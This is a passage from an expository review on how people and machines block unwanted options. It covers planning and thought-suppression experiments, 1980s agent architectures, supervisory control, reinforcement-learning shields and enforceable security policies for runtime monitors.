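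In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) tested the prediction on 30 unmedicated depressed people and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned, and the depressed group did not prune less. The data were nearly four times as likely if the groups pruned equally as if they pruned differently. Among the depressed people, pruning was also unrelated to symptom severity. Their depression was mild or moderate, so the result may not apply to severe cases. The researchers also did not measure the patients' serotonin.

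Pruning has replicated better than its link with depression. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) again reported reflexive pruning after large losses but, according to Faulkner and colleagues, no link with depressive symptoms. *The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning* (Lally, Huys and colleagues, 2017) studied brain activity during the task and estimated the chance of stopping after a large loss at about 0.6. Healthy people in the 2022 study stopped at a similar rate, slightly higher than in the 2012 study.

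These replications come from largely the same group of researchers and use the same kind of task, which weakens them as evidence. The 2022 study used only the 140-pence loss, so it confirmed that people prune but did not retest the more surprising claim that they keep pruning even when it costs them money.

Its best-fitting model also gave the large gain about three times as much weight as the large loss, whereas in 2012 the loss had counted for more. Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't cleanly separate pruning from a taste for risk. A model that assumes people often stop at a loss may need to weight gains heavily to explain why they sometimes continue past one. The figure of 0.6 therefore depends partly on the model.

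### Trying not to think of something

In other experiments, researchers tell people what not to think about. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever it came to mind. Most couldn't keep it out. When the researchers then told them to think of the bear, they thought of it more often than students who had been allowed to do so from the start. This increase is called the rebound effect. It was smaller when students had a specific replacement thought, a red Volkswagen.

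Wegner later proposed that suppression involves two processes. One looks for something else to think about, while the other checks whether the unwanted thought has returned. The second process has to keep some representation of the bear to recognise it, and so helps bring it back. In a 2001 meta-analysis of 28 controlled studies, Jonathan Abramowitz and colleagues found a small to moderate rebound effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. Its size depended on the kind of thought and on how the researchers measured the rebound.

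Michael Anderson and Collin Green found something close to the opposite in 2001, using the think/no-think task. People learned pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then saw the first word of some pairs, up to 16 times, and had either to recall the second word or to keep it from coming to mind. On a later test, they remembered fewer of the words they had suppressed than of words from pairs they had learned but not seen during this phase. The same happened when the test used a new clue, such as "insect" and the first letter, so the forgetting wasn't just due to learning a different response to "ordeal".

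Some attempts to repeat this have failed. John Bulevich and colleagues found no reliable forgetting in three experiments published in 2006. In 2020, Ineke Wessel and colleagues reported two replication attempts left unpublished since the 2000s, and noted that the published literature contained few null results. A 2021 meta-analysis of 25 studies by Davide Stramaccia and colleagues found a small to moderate effect in healthy people, about 0.28 standard deviations. If failed attempts are more likely to stay unpublished, the true effect may be smaller.

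The two tasks may give different results because the white-bear instruction makes people keep checking for one thought. In the think/no-think task, people instead practise responding to a cue that usually comes before the thought, which is closer to how a censor would learn. At first the unwanted word often comes to mind and people have to push it out, as a suppressor would, but with practice it intrudes less often.

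Even so, what people learn in this task falls short of a censor in two ways. They follow a conscious instruction, while a censor would act because of past mistakes, without the person having to remember what to avoid. The effect on memory is also too broad. A censor should block an idea only in the situations where it causes trouble, but if people forget "roach" even when the clue is "insect", they have partly lost the word for other uses.

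### Do censors work unnoticed?

Minsky claimed that censors keep bad ideas from arising and that people don't notice this happening. Pruning partly supports the first half of the claim, because something does seem to keep people from considering the moves that follow a large loss. But they have to think of the loss first, and in the planning task a symbol on the screen reminded them of it. Pruning therefore acts like a suppressor on the losing move and like a censor only on the later moves, which include the good ones.

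Pruning may also be less sophisticated than Minsky's censors, which learn from particular failures. In Huys and colleagues' account, it is a general reaction to large losses that occurs whether or not it helps. Sezener and colleagues propose instead that people adjust their pruning by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks, rather than by consulting a stored record of mistakes.

There is little evidence that people cut off bad options without noticing. The planning models use key presses, which don't show whether people noticed that they had stopped thinking ahead. In the thought-suppression experiments, people knew what they were trying to avoid.

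A person can also fail to consider an option without blocking it. *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015), a commentary on the 2015 planning study, suggests that people break a long problem into shorter paths and retrieve familiar ones from memory. Someone who retrieves a familiar path may never think of the alternatives, good or bad. To find a censor, researchers would need to show that an option used to come to mind in a certain situation, stopped coming to mind there after it led to a mistake, and could still come to mind elsewhere.

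## How did early agent designs build in blocking and filtering?

Early designers usually built in blocking by letting one part of an agent overrule another part or narrow its choices. This makes blocking easier to study in machines than in people, because we can read the design to see whether an agent blocked an option or never generated it. Four designs from the 1980s differ in what they block, when and why they block it, and what can lift the block.

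### Layers that override one another

In the mid-1980s, most mobile robots worked through a chain of steps, from sensing to mapping to planning to moving. Rodney Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work into layers of behaviour instead. The bottom layer, which could run by itself, kept the robot from touching things. The next made it wander, and a third, only partly finished, looked for distant places and headed towards them. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one.

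Each layer consists of small modules that send messages along wires, and a higher layer can interfere with them in two ways. In inhibition, its signal goes to a module's output and blocks anything the module sends along that line for a fixed time. In suppression, its signal goes to a module's input and replaces the usual messages for a fixed time. Unlike Minsky's suppressors, which only veto a command, suppression in Brooks's sense also supplies a new one.

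For example, the bottom layer contains a module called Runaway, which turns the robot away from nearby obstacles. When Brooks added the wandering layer, its Avoid module sent turn commands that replaced Runaway's. The block expires unless the higher layer renews it, so if the higher layer fails or is slow, the lower one regains control. Runaway keeps working throughout because it receives no signal that its messages are blocked.

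A higher layer overrides a lower one because Brooks wired it that way, whether or not the action it blocks is harmful. Here it blocks a reflex that protects the robot from collisions. This is reasonably safe because Avoid also takes the obstacles into account, and because Brooks left another safeguard in place, a module called Collide. Collide sends a halt signal whenever the sonar detects something straight ahead, which stops the robot if it is already moving. Collide is therefore a corrector, and a very simple one, because it doesn't check whether the robot is moving before it sends the signal. If the robot is standing still, the signal has no effect.

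The robot hit nothing in several hours of operation, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles deliberately moved slowly. It sometimes got stuck. If a sonar error gave it a goal on the far side of a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, so Avoid sent no command and the robot sat still. Another module then detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal.

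### Routines that compete

In 1980, the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a model of how people control everyday actions. They called a learned routine, such as pouring tea or changing gear, a schema. Each schema has a level of activation, which rises when something in the situation or a larger routine triggers it. Schemas that conflict, for example because they need the same hand, inhibit one another. A person carries out a schema when its activation passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice called this competition between schemas "contention scheduling".

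Contention scheduling alone would not let people override their habits. Norman and Shallice therefore added a supervisory attentional system, which they thought people need for planning, for new or dangerous situations, and for resisting a habit or temptation. It influences action indirectly by raising the activation of some schemas and lowering that of others, and the action still depends on which schemas win the competition.

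Suppose a driver wants to go to the shops on a Saturday. At the usual junction, the habit of turning left towards work has an activation of 0.8, and turning right towards the shops has 0.6. If the supervisory system adds 0.3 to the right turn, the driver reaches the shops. If a conversation occupies the supervisory system, the driver may end up at work.

Blocking in this model varies in strength, and a strong enough trigger can overcome it. Shallice used this to explain why some people with frontal lobe damage pick up and use whatever objects are in front of them without being asked. If the damage weakens the supervisory system, the schema that the object triggers will win. The model fits these cases well, but it doesn't explain how the supervisory system selects which schemas to oppose. In 2000, Richard Cooper and Shallice published a computer simulation of contention scheduling, using the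 task of making instant coffee. It simulated the competition between routines but not the supervisory system.

### Prohibitions in Soar

Soar can block an action absolutely. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing it in the early 1980s as a general model of intelligence built from if-then rules. It is still one of the best-known designs of its kind, and *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) found it in most of the surveys and catalogues it examined.

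Soar repeatedly chooses an operator, which is a single step in acting or thinking. Rules that match the current situation propose operators and attach preferences to them. Some preferences rank the candidates, for example by marking one as better than another or as the best. A "reject" or "prohibit" preference removes an operator from the candidates, no matter how many rules rank it highly.

The preference "require", which means that the agent must choose the operator, overrides "reject" but not "prohibit". If some rules require an operator and another prohibits it, Soar reaches an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve the conflict. It also reaches an impasse if the rules remove every candidate. The agent's task is then to find another operator, whereas Brooks's robot needed a separate module to notice that it had stopped.

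Suppose a robot running Soar has to fetch the salt from behind a lit candle. Several rules may mark reaching across as the best operator, but a single rule that prohibits it while the candle is lit overrides them all, however much the robot would gain by reaching. When someone blows out the candle, that rule no longer matches, so Soar withdraws the prohibition and the robot can reach across.

"Prohibit" is a suppressor because it blocks an operator that a rule has already proposed. A programmer could get something closer to a censor by restricting the rule that proposes the operator, so that it never becomes a candidate while the candle is lit. In both cases, Soar provides only the means of blocking, and the agent still needs rules that identify the right things to block. The same is true of Patrick Winston's censored rules, another 1980s design, in which a censor switches off a rule in exceptional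 cases.

### Plans as filters

An agent may also block options because it has no time to think about them. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) started from the problem that the world can change while an agent deliberates, which may undermine the assumptions it is using. They argued that plans help because an agent that has settled on one can stop considering most alternatives. Researchers later called their design IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture).

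In IRMA, one component looks for ways to carry out existing plans, while another proposes options in response to changes in the world, including new threats. A compatibility filter then checks whether the agent could carry out each option along with its existing plans. The agent deliberates over the compatible options, weighing them against each other. The filter blocks incompatible options unless they meet a condition in a separate override mechanism, in which case the agent deliberates about whether to keep its plan or switch to the new option.

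The filter is useful only if it takes much less work than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends to do. They accept that a filter this simple will make mistakes, letting through some incompatible options if it is "leaky" and blocking some compatible ones if it is "clogged".

The filter also blocks more options when plans are more detailed. If someone intends to buy a book with cash, the filter will block spending all their cash on lunch. If they intend only to buy the book, they can still have the lunch and pay for the book by card. Bratman and colleagues recommend leaving plans partly open, mainly because agents can't predict the future well enough to make detailed plans worthwhile.

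This filter saves the agent thinking time but does not test whether an option is harmful. Suppose a repair robot plans to replace the picture tube in an old computer terminal. Leaving the power on while it works may be dangerous but is compatible with the plan, so the option passes the filter, and the robot has to recognise the danger when it deliberates. Stopping to put out a fire in the next room is incompatible with finishing the repair on time, so the filter blocks it unless the designer has made fires a condition for overriding the filter.

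A filter can also save thinking time without comparing options with plans. Timothy Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, designed a warehouse agent that multiplies each goal's importance by its current relevance and considers the goal only if the result exceeds a threshold. The agent may therefore tidy a room before working on a more important order if the customer won't arrive for hours. The threshold rises when the agent's planner is busy. If the agent considers a goal but decides not to pursue it yet, it can come back to it later.

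Norman also points out that an IRMA agent has to generate its options before it can filter them, and generating them takes a lot of computation if there are many possible goals. A censor would avoid some of this computation by keeping the options from arising.

The table compares the four designs from the 1980s.

| Design | What it blocks | When | Grounds | What lifts the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
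| Subsumption | a message between modules | at the module's input or output | a higher layer has sent a signal | the fixed time runs out |
| Contention scheduling | a routine | before its activation reaches the threshold | a rival is more active, or the supervisory system opposes it | a stronger trigger or weaker opposition |
| Soar | an operator | after a rule proposes it, before selection | a rule rejects or prohibits it | the rule stops matching; "require" also overrides "reject" |
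| Compatibility filter | an option | after the agent generates it, before deliberation | it conflicts with an existing plan | an override, or the agent drops the plan |

### When the filter is right and when it is wrong

Bratman and colleagues distinguish four cases in which an option conflicts with a plan. In two of them, the override lets the option through, and after deliberating the agent either changes its plan or keeps it. In the other two, the filter blocks the option, and deliberation would have led the agent either to change its plan or to keep it. Deliberation takes time that the agent could have spent on something else, so they split the two cases in which the plan changes, or would have changed, according to whether the improvement is worth that time.

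They illustrate the six resulting situations with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has come to fix a terminal with a faulty display. It expects that the picture tube has burned out, so it has brought a new one and plans to install it.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | What happens | Was the filter's decision right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | yes | Rosie turns it up and saves the cost of a tube | yes |
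| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better than replacing it | yes | Rosie repairs it, but choosing takes longer than the gain is worth | no |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | yes | Rosie replaces it as planned, having wasted time | no |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one Rosie brought | no | Rosie would have kept its plan anyway | yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the tubes would be easy | no | Rosie misses a worthwhile improvement | no |
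| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the tubes would delay important work | no | Rosie uses a slightly worse tube but saves time | yes |

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it doesn't. Either can be a mistake, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider when it finds another way to fix the display, even though this will sometimes waste time. It should usually ignore a spare tube if the available tubes are nearly the same, even though it will sometimes miss a better one.

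No override mechanism can avoid these mistakes altogether. If one let an option through only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip deliberation and adopt every option that got through. But the override mechanism would then have to do the deliberating itself, so the filter would save no effort. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead adjust its override mechanism, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

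### Testing the filter in Tileworld

The best balance between caution and boldness should depend on the agent's surroundings. To study this, Pollack and Ringuette (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990) built a simulated world in which a robot moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to score points. New holes appear as the robot works, so it often has to choose between its current target and a new one. The researchers made both the robot and its world adjustable so they could compare the same strategy in different environments.

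They varied the strictness of the filter by changing a single number, *v*. As the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), the robot reconsiders its target when

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > *v*

If *v* is large, the robot ignores all but the most valuable new holes. If *v* is zero, it considers any hole worth more than its target. A negative *v* lets it consider some holes worth less, which can make sense if they are closer. If *v* is minus infinity, the filter blocks nothing.

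When the robot does deliberate, it can choose the hole with the highest score or use a more sophisticated estimate that takes distance into account:

likely value = score ÷ (distance from robot to hole + twice the total distance from the hole to the tiles needed)

Suppose the robot is heading for a 6-point hole two steps away. The hole needs one tile, which is one step from it, so its likely value is 6 ÷ (2 + 2), or 1.5. A 12-point hole then appears four steps away. It needs two tiles, one and three steps from the hole, so its likely value is 12 ÷ (4 + 8), or 1. With *v* at 5, the 6-point difference is enough to make the robot reconsider, but its caution gains nothing because the first hole still has the higher likely value and the robot keeps it as its target. With *v* at 7, the robot would have ignored the new hole and saved the time spent reconsidering.

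Tileworld is so simple that a robot can compare holes with very little effort. Pollack and Ringuette acknowledged that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is this simple. Tileworld can show how different settings affect performance, but it is a poor test of how much a filter would help an agent whose decisions take a lot of thought.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a version of Tileworld to vary how committed an agent was to its plans. Cautious agents reconsidered their plans at every tick of the simulation's clock, bold agents only after finishing their current plan, and a third group after a fixed, intermediate number of ticks. All three groups kept to these schedules regardless of what had happened in the meantime.

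According to Cariani, bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering plans that were still good, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast, presumably because a plan could become outdated before the agent had finished it.

Cariani expects a filter that responds to changes in the world to do better than one that reconsiders on a schedule. This seems likely, since an agent on a schedule may deliberate when nothing has changed and miss an opportunity that appears just afterwards. But the advantage will depend on whether the filter can detect important changes with little computation.

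### When to reopen a settled plan

Bratman and colleagues left open what should trigger an override. Pollack and Ringuette's rule works only for agents that collect points, and not for all of those. An agent that wants to reach a target score as soon as possible may do better with a small hole nearby than with a valuable one far away. An agent could instead reconsider whenever a new option seems much better overall, but Cariani objects that judging how good an option is overall takes about as much effort as deliberating about it.

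His own proposal uses what he calls known determinants, which are factors that affect how desirable an option is and that the agent can assess at almost no cost. In Tileworld, these include the points for a hole and its distance. The agent should reconsider its plan if an incompatible option is much better on at least one of these factors:

*d<sub>i</sub>*(new option) − *d<sub>i</sub>*(current plan) > *τ<sub>i</sub>*

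Here *d<sub>i</sub>* measures how good an option is on factor *i*, and *τ<sub>i</sub>* is the improvement needed on that factor. Each factor can have its own threshold. The agent compares the new option only with the part of its plan that covers the same decision, such as which hole to fill next.

Suppose an agent is heading for a 3-point hole four steps away, and its thresholds for extra points and steps saved are both 3. If a 7-point hole appears 12 steps away, the agent reconsiders because the new hole is worth 4 points more, although it may decide that the hole is too far. If a 5-point hole appears two steps away instead, it is worth only 2 points more and is only two steps closer. Neither improvement passes its threshold, so the filter blocks the hole even though it is closer and more valuable. Lower thresholds would let it through but would also make the agent deliberate more often.

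Cariani presents this as a general principle that designers could adapt to different tasks. He works through a Tileworld example but runs no simulations, and he says that researchers should test his proposal against the alternatives. The proposal would also make an agent sensitive to harm only if the agent can assess the harm with little computation. A robot that can quickly tell that one route is much safer than another would reconsider its route, but it could miss a danger that takes more computation to recognise.

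### A gate that can be partly closed

These filters either let an option through or block it. *From S3Q Theory to Implementation* (Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent with an adjustable suppression gate that can also weaken a movement. The agent is designed for research on machine consciousness, and the gate is mainly meant to let it imagine actions without carrying them out.

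The agent predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses one. The gate then multiplies the strength of the movement by 1 − *g*, where *g* ranges from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed). It closes when the agent is imagining or asleep, and also when the agent is surprised. Their suggested formula for the effect of surprise is

*g* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*κ*(*ε* − *θ*)</sup>)

Here *ε* is the agent's surprise, measured as its largest prediction error relative to the error it expected, *θ* is the surprise at which the gate is half closed, and *κ* controls how sharply it closes. If *θ* is 3 and *κ* is 2, the gate lets through about 88% of the movement at a surprise of 2, half at 3, and about 12% at 4. Reflexes open the gate completely.

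The gate acts after the agent has chosen an action, so it can suppress that action, and it acts continuously, so it can also weaken a movement already under way. But it responds to surprise, not harm. If the agent correctly predicts that it will burn its hand, the gate stays open, and only the earlier choice between actions can prevent the burn. Grinberg and colleagues acknowledge that surprise doesn't measure how bad something is, so they add a separate prediction of whether the outcome will be good or bad. A very surprising and unpleasant event should make the agent withdraw, while a very surprising but harmless one should open the gate so that the agent can explore. The formula can't produce this exploration by itself, because more surprise always closes the gate further.

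They compare the gate with the basal ganglia, which hold movements back until the brain releases them. The comparison is imperfect because their agent moves by default and the gate has to hold it back. They have not yet reported any tests of the design. Even if the design works as intended, partly closing the gate may not make an action safer, since a hand moving towards a flame at half strength may still get burned.

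## When does a last-moment veto come too late?

A last-moment veto comes too late if the agent can reach a state where it hasn't yet caused harm but every remaining action might. A driver heading towards a wall ten metres away at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but blocking the next bad action no longer helps. As Minsky recognised, something has to intervene before the agent reaches that state. Engineers can calculate how early by working backwards from the harm.

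### When blocking the last step is enough

Suppose the world is always in one of a finite number of states. In each state *s* the agent picks an action *a*, and then events it doesn't control, such as a gust of wind or another driver's move, help determine the next state. Let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that may come next. Some states are bad, and the agent must never enter one.

A last-moment veto blocks *a* in *s* if *T*(*s*, *a*) contains a bad state, and allows every other action. It is enough exactly when this condition holds:

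*every state that the agent can reach through allowed actions has at least one allowed action.*

If the condition holds, the agent always has an action that can't lead straight to a bad state, so it never has to enter one. If the condition fails, some series of allowed actions and unlucky events will take the agent to a state where every action could lead straight to a bad state. The veto must then let one of these actions through or leave the agent doing nothing. Doing nothing is also an action, because the world keeps changing in the meantime, so it too could lead straight to a bad state.

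The condition always holds if the agent can safely do nothing. If a filter refuses a program's request to delete a file, the file stays where it is. The diner who wants the salt can also leave a hand on the table for as long as necessary. The condition tends to fail when something is already moving or a deadline is approaching, as when a finger has passed the point of no return in a stop-signal experiment.

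The condition holds if the veto is enough to keep every possible agent safe, including one that takes every risk the veto allows. A cautious agent may stay safe even if the condition fails.

### Working backwards from the harm

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a bad state, though it is not yet in one. The following procedure finds every dead end.

1. Start with a set *D* that contains only the bad states.
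2. Go through the states outside *D* and find those in which every available action may lead into *D*. Add them to *D*.
3. If step 2 added any states, repeat it with the larger set. Otherwise stop. The dead ends are the states in *D* that are not themselves bad.
4. In each state outside *D*, allow the actions that cannot lead into *D* and block the rest.

In symbols, *D*<sub>0</sub> is the set of bad states, and each round produces

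*D*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *D*<sub>*i*</sub> ∪ {*s* : for every action *a*, *T*(*s*, *a*) contains a state in *D*<sub>*i*</sub>}

The procedure must end, because there are finitely many states and every round except the last adds at least one to *D*. When it ends, each state outside *D* has an action that is certain to keep the agent outside *D*, since otherwise step 2 would have added that state. An agent that starts outside *D* can therefore stay outside forever.

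No filter can guarantee safety once the agent is in *D*. If the agent is in a state that was added to *D* in round 3, then whatever it does, events may take it to a state added in round 2 or earlier, then to one added in round 1 or earlier, and then to a bad state. The agent may still escape, but only by luck.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a faster method than checking every state in every round. The program keeps a list of the allowed actions in each state and first crosses off every action that may break the rule immediately. Whenever a state has no actions left, the program adds it to a queue. It then takes states from the queue one at a time and crosses off any action that may lead to them. The program can cross off each action only once, so it eventually finishes.

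### A robot near a ledge

A robot is moving along a row of cells towards a ledge. At each step it can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and then it moves forward that new number of cells. Its state is its speed *v* and the number of free cells before the ledge.

To stop from speed *v*, the robot has to brake at every step. It moves *v* − 1 cells, then *v* − 2, and so on down to zero. It can therefore stop in time only if the number of free cells is at least

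(*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2

The backward procedure gives the same answer. If the robot's top speed is 5, the table shows how many free cells it needs at each speed to stay out of *D*.

| Speed | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

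Round 1 adds the states in which the robot goes over the ledge at the next step even if it brakes. At speed 5, for example, the robot still moves four cells when it brakes. Round 2 adds the states in which braking leads to a round 1 state. A fifth round would add no more states.

Now suppose the robot has speed 3 and five free cells.

| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Free cells needed |
|---|---|---|---|
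| Speed up | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Hold speed | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Brake | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Only braking is safe, although the robot can't reach the ledge on this step. Even if it sped up, it would move four cells and still be short of the edge.

A last-moment veto checks only one step ahead, so it allows all three actions. If the robot holds its speed, it has two free cells left. The veto then blocks everything except braking, which takes the robot to the last cell before the ledge at speed 2. Even if the robot brakes again, it must move one cell on the next step and go over the ledge, so the veto has no safe action left to allow.

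A filter that looked two steps ahead would block holding speed in the second of these states, but it would still let the robot reach that state. At a top speed of 1, a last-moment veto is enough. At 3, the filter has to look three steps ahead, and at 5, five. A filter that already has the full set *D* needs to look only one step ahead, because *D* contains the results of looking further.

The robot may also face events it can't control. Suppose the floor is wet, and the robot may slide one extra cell on any step in which it moves. To be sure of stopping from speed 3, it now needs five free cells instead of three. With four free cells it is in a dead end, although it will go over only if it slides twice. The procedure treats a one-in-a-million slide the same as a common one.

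### Supervisory control

The method comes from supervisory control, a theory that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published in 1982. They wanted to control systems, such as factories and computer networks, in which events happen at irregular moments. They divided the events into controllable ones, which an outside "supervisor" can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. The supervisor watches events as they happen and decides which controllable ones to forbid next. It does not make any events happen.

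Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a machine that can be idle, working or down. It can start work, finish, break down or return from repair. A supervisor can stop the machine from starting but can't stop it from breaking down.

Suppose a workshop has two of these machines and they must never both be down. A last-moment veto is useless here because the last step is a breakdown, which the supervisor can't block. If one machine is down and the other is working, the second may break down too. If both are working, they may break down one after the other. The supervisor therefore has to keep one machine idle whenever the other is working or down, even though often neither would have broken down.

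Forbidding every controllable event would often keep a system safe but make it useless, so Ramadge and Wonham looked for the most permissive supervisor, which forbids only what the rule requires. They proved that a single best supervisor exists if the supervisor can see every event. A set of event sequences is "controllable" if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. If two controllable sets obey the rule, so does their union, which is also controllable. The union of all controllable sets that obey the rule is therefore the largest such set.

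In their history of the field, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall an early anonymous reviewer who wrote that finite automata, the simple state machines the theory uses, "have no place in control engineering".

The number of states was a more serious problem. The time needed to compute the best supervisor grows only polynomially with the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system. Ten machines with five states each have almost 10 million joint states.

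One response is to compute a separate supervisor for each rule, but Wonham and colleagues warn that the supervisors may then bring the system to a standstill. Suppose our robot is moving at speed 3 with five free cells ahead, and another robot is following too closely for ours to slow down safely. The supervisor for the ledge allows only braking, while the supervisor for the robot behind forbids it. No action satisfies both supervisors, although each allows a safe action under its own rule. Computing the two rules together would have revealed this conflict earlier and kept the robot out of it.

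There may also be no single best supervisor if the supervisor cannot observe some events. Suppose a plant must never both open a drain and start a pump, and the supervisor gets no signal when the drain opens. It can forbid opening the drain or forbid starting the pump. Either choice is safe, and neither is more permissive than the other, but allowing both actions would be dangerous.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

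In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues used the backward method to keep such an agent safe while it learns. Their shield is a filter, computed from a safety rule and a model of the environment, that allows only actions after which the agent can still keep the rule. The model can be much simpler than the real environment, as long as it includes every possible event relevant to the rule.

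The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. It resembles a censor because the agent never considers the unsafe ones. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, so it is a suppressor that also supplies an alternative. In the ledge example, a preemptive shield would offer the robot only braking, while a post-posed shield would let it choose to hold its speed and then make it brake. If the agent ranks several actions, the post-posed shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

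Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when a valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry. After each change, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds to limit wear.

Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. The level can rise by 6 litres in that time if nothing flows out, so the shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. A last-moment veto would let it open at 97, since the level can't exceed 99 a second later. But by then the tank might overflow if the valve stayed open, and closing it would break the three-second rule. The shield also keeps the valve from closing below 4 litres, because the tank could run dry before the valve was allowed to open again.

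#### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield of this kind never breaks the rule and always has at least one allowed action. This follows from the backward computation, which guarantees that every state outside *D* has an action that keeps the agent outside *D*. The shield allows only such actions.

They also prove minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if safety requires it. If the shield blocks an action, then according to the model, taking that action could have led to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. There is therefore an environment that fits both the model and everything that has happened so far, and in which allowing the action creates a real risk of a violation. The shield can't rule out this environment, so it has to block the action.

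This proof doesn't rule out false blocks, because the actual environment may be less dangerous than the model allows. If the inflow to the tank never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still block it because the model allows for 2 litres per second. Minimal interference therefore means blocking as little as possible given the model, and a vaguer model leads to more blocking.

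#### Experiments with shields

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. It therefore needed slightly more than 20 pixels to turn away from a wall straight ahead, so a veto on the last step would have come far too late. The shield received a warning when the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

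The car with the shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without it, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. Computing the shield took two seconds.

Another agent learned to play *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine picks up divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen but no divers. With the shield, the agent broke neither rule and scored about as well as without it. But the shield got its inputs, such as the oxygen level, directly from the game's simulator, while the agent had only the screen images. A robot's shield would have to rely on sensors, which can be wrong.

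### Monitors that can only halt a program

In computer security, a monitor can often block an action only by halting the program. It checks each step just before the program takes it and halts the program if the step would break a rule. Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules such a monitor can enforce.

Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program and halts it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. A program that breaks such a rule does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. For example, to enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program when it tries to send a message.

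A halting monitor can't ensure that a seller delivers what a customer has paid for. After the payment, it can keep the seller's program from doing anything except deliver, but the program may then do nothing. The program never reaches a step where it has definitely broken the rule, because it might still deliver later.

The monitor also cannot exactly enforce the rule that a program must not leak secrets. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only what the program does this time. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all messages after the program reads a file, but this would also block harmless messages.

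Some safety properties are also impossible to enforce. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody should have to wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the passing of time causes it, and the monitor can't stop time. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program.

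In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) turned this into an exact condition for when a monitor can enforce a rule. Like Ramadge and Wonham, they separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Whenever a program breaks the rule, the step that made the violation irreparable must be one the monitor could have prevented. The monitor must also be able to compute whether each step is allowed.

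Basin and colleagues compare two rules. Under the first, nobody may log in for three time units after a failed attempt. A monitor can't undo the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse the next login, so it can enforce this rule. Under the second, the program must deliver an answer within three time units of a request. This rule is broken when the clock ticks past the deadline without an answer, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. It could refuse every request, but then it would also refuse those that the program would have answered in time, and Basin and colleagues don't count that as enforcing the rule.

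Dead ends also explain these results. Halting is an extra action that the monitor can take in any state. If it always leads to a state that is safe and stays safe, there are no dead ends and a last-moment veto is enough. The deadline rule creates dead ends because the clock keeps running after the program has stopped.

### When stopping is unsafe

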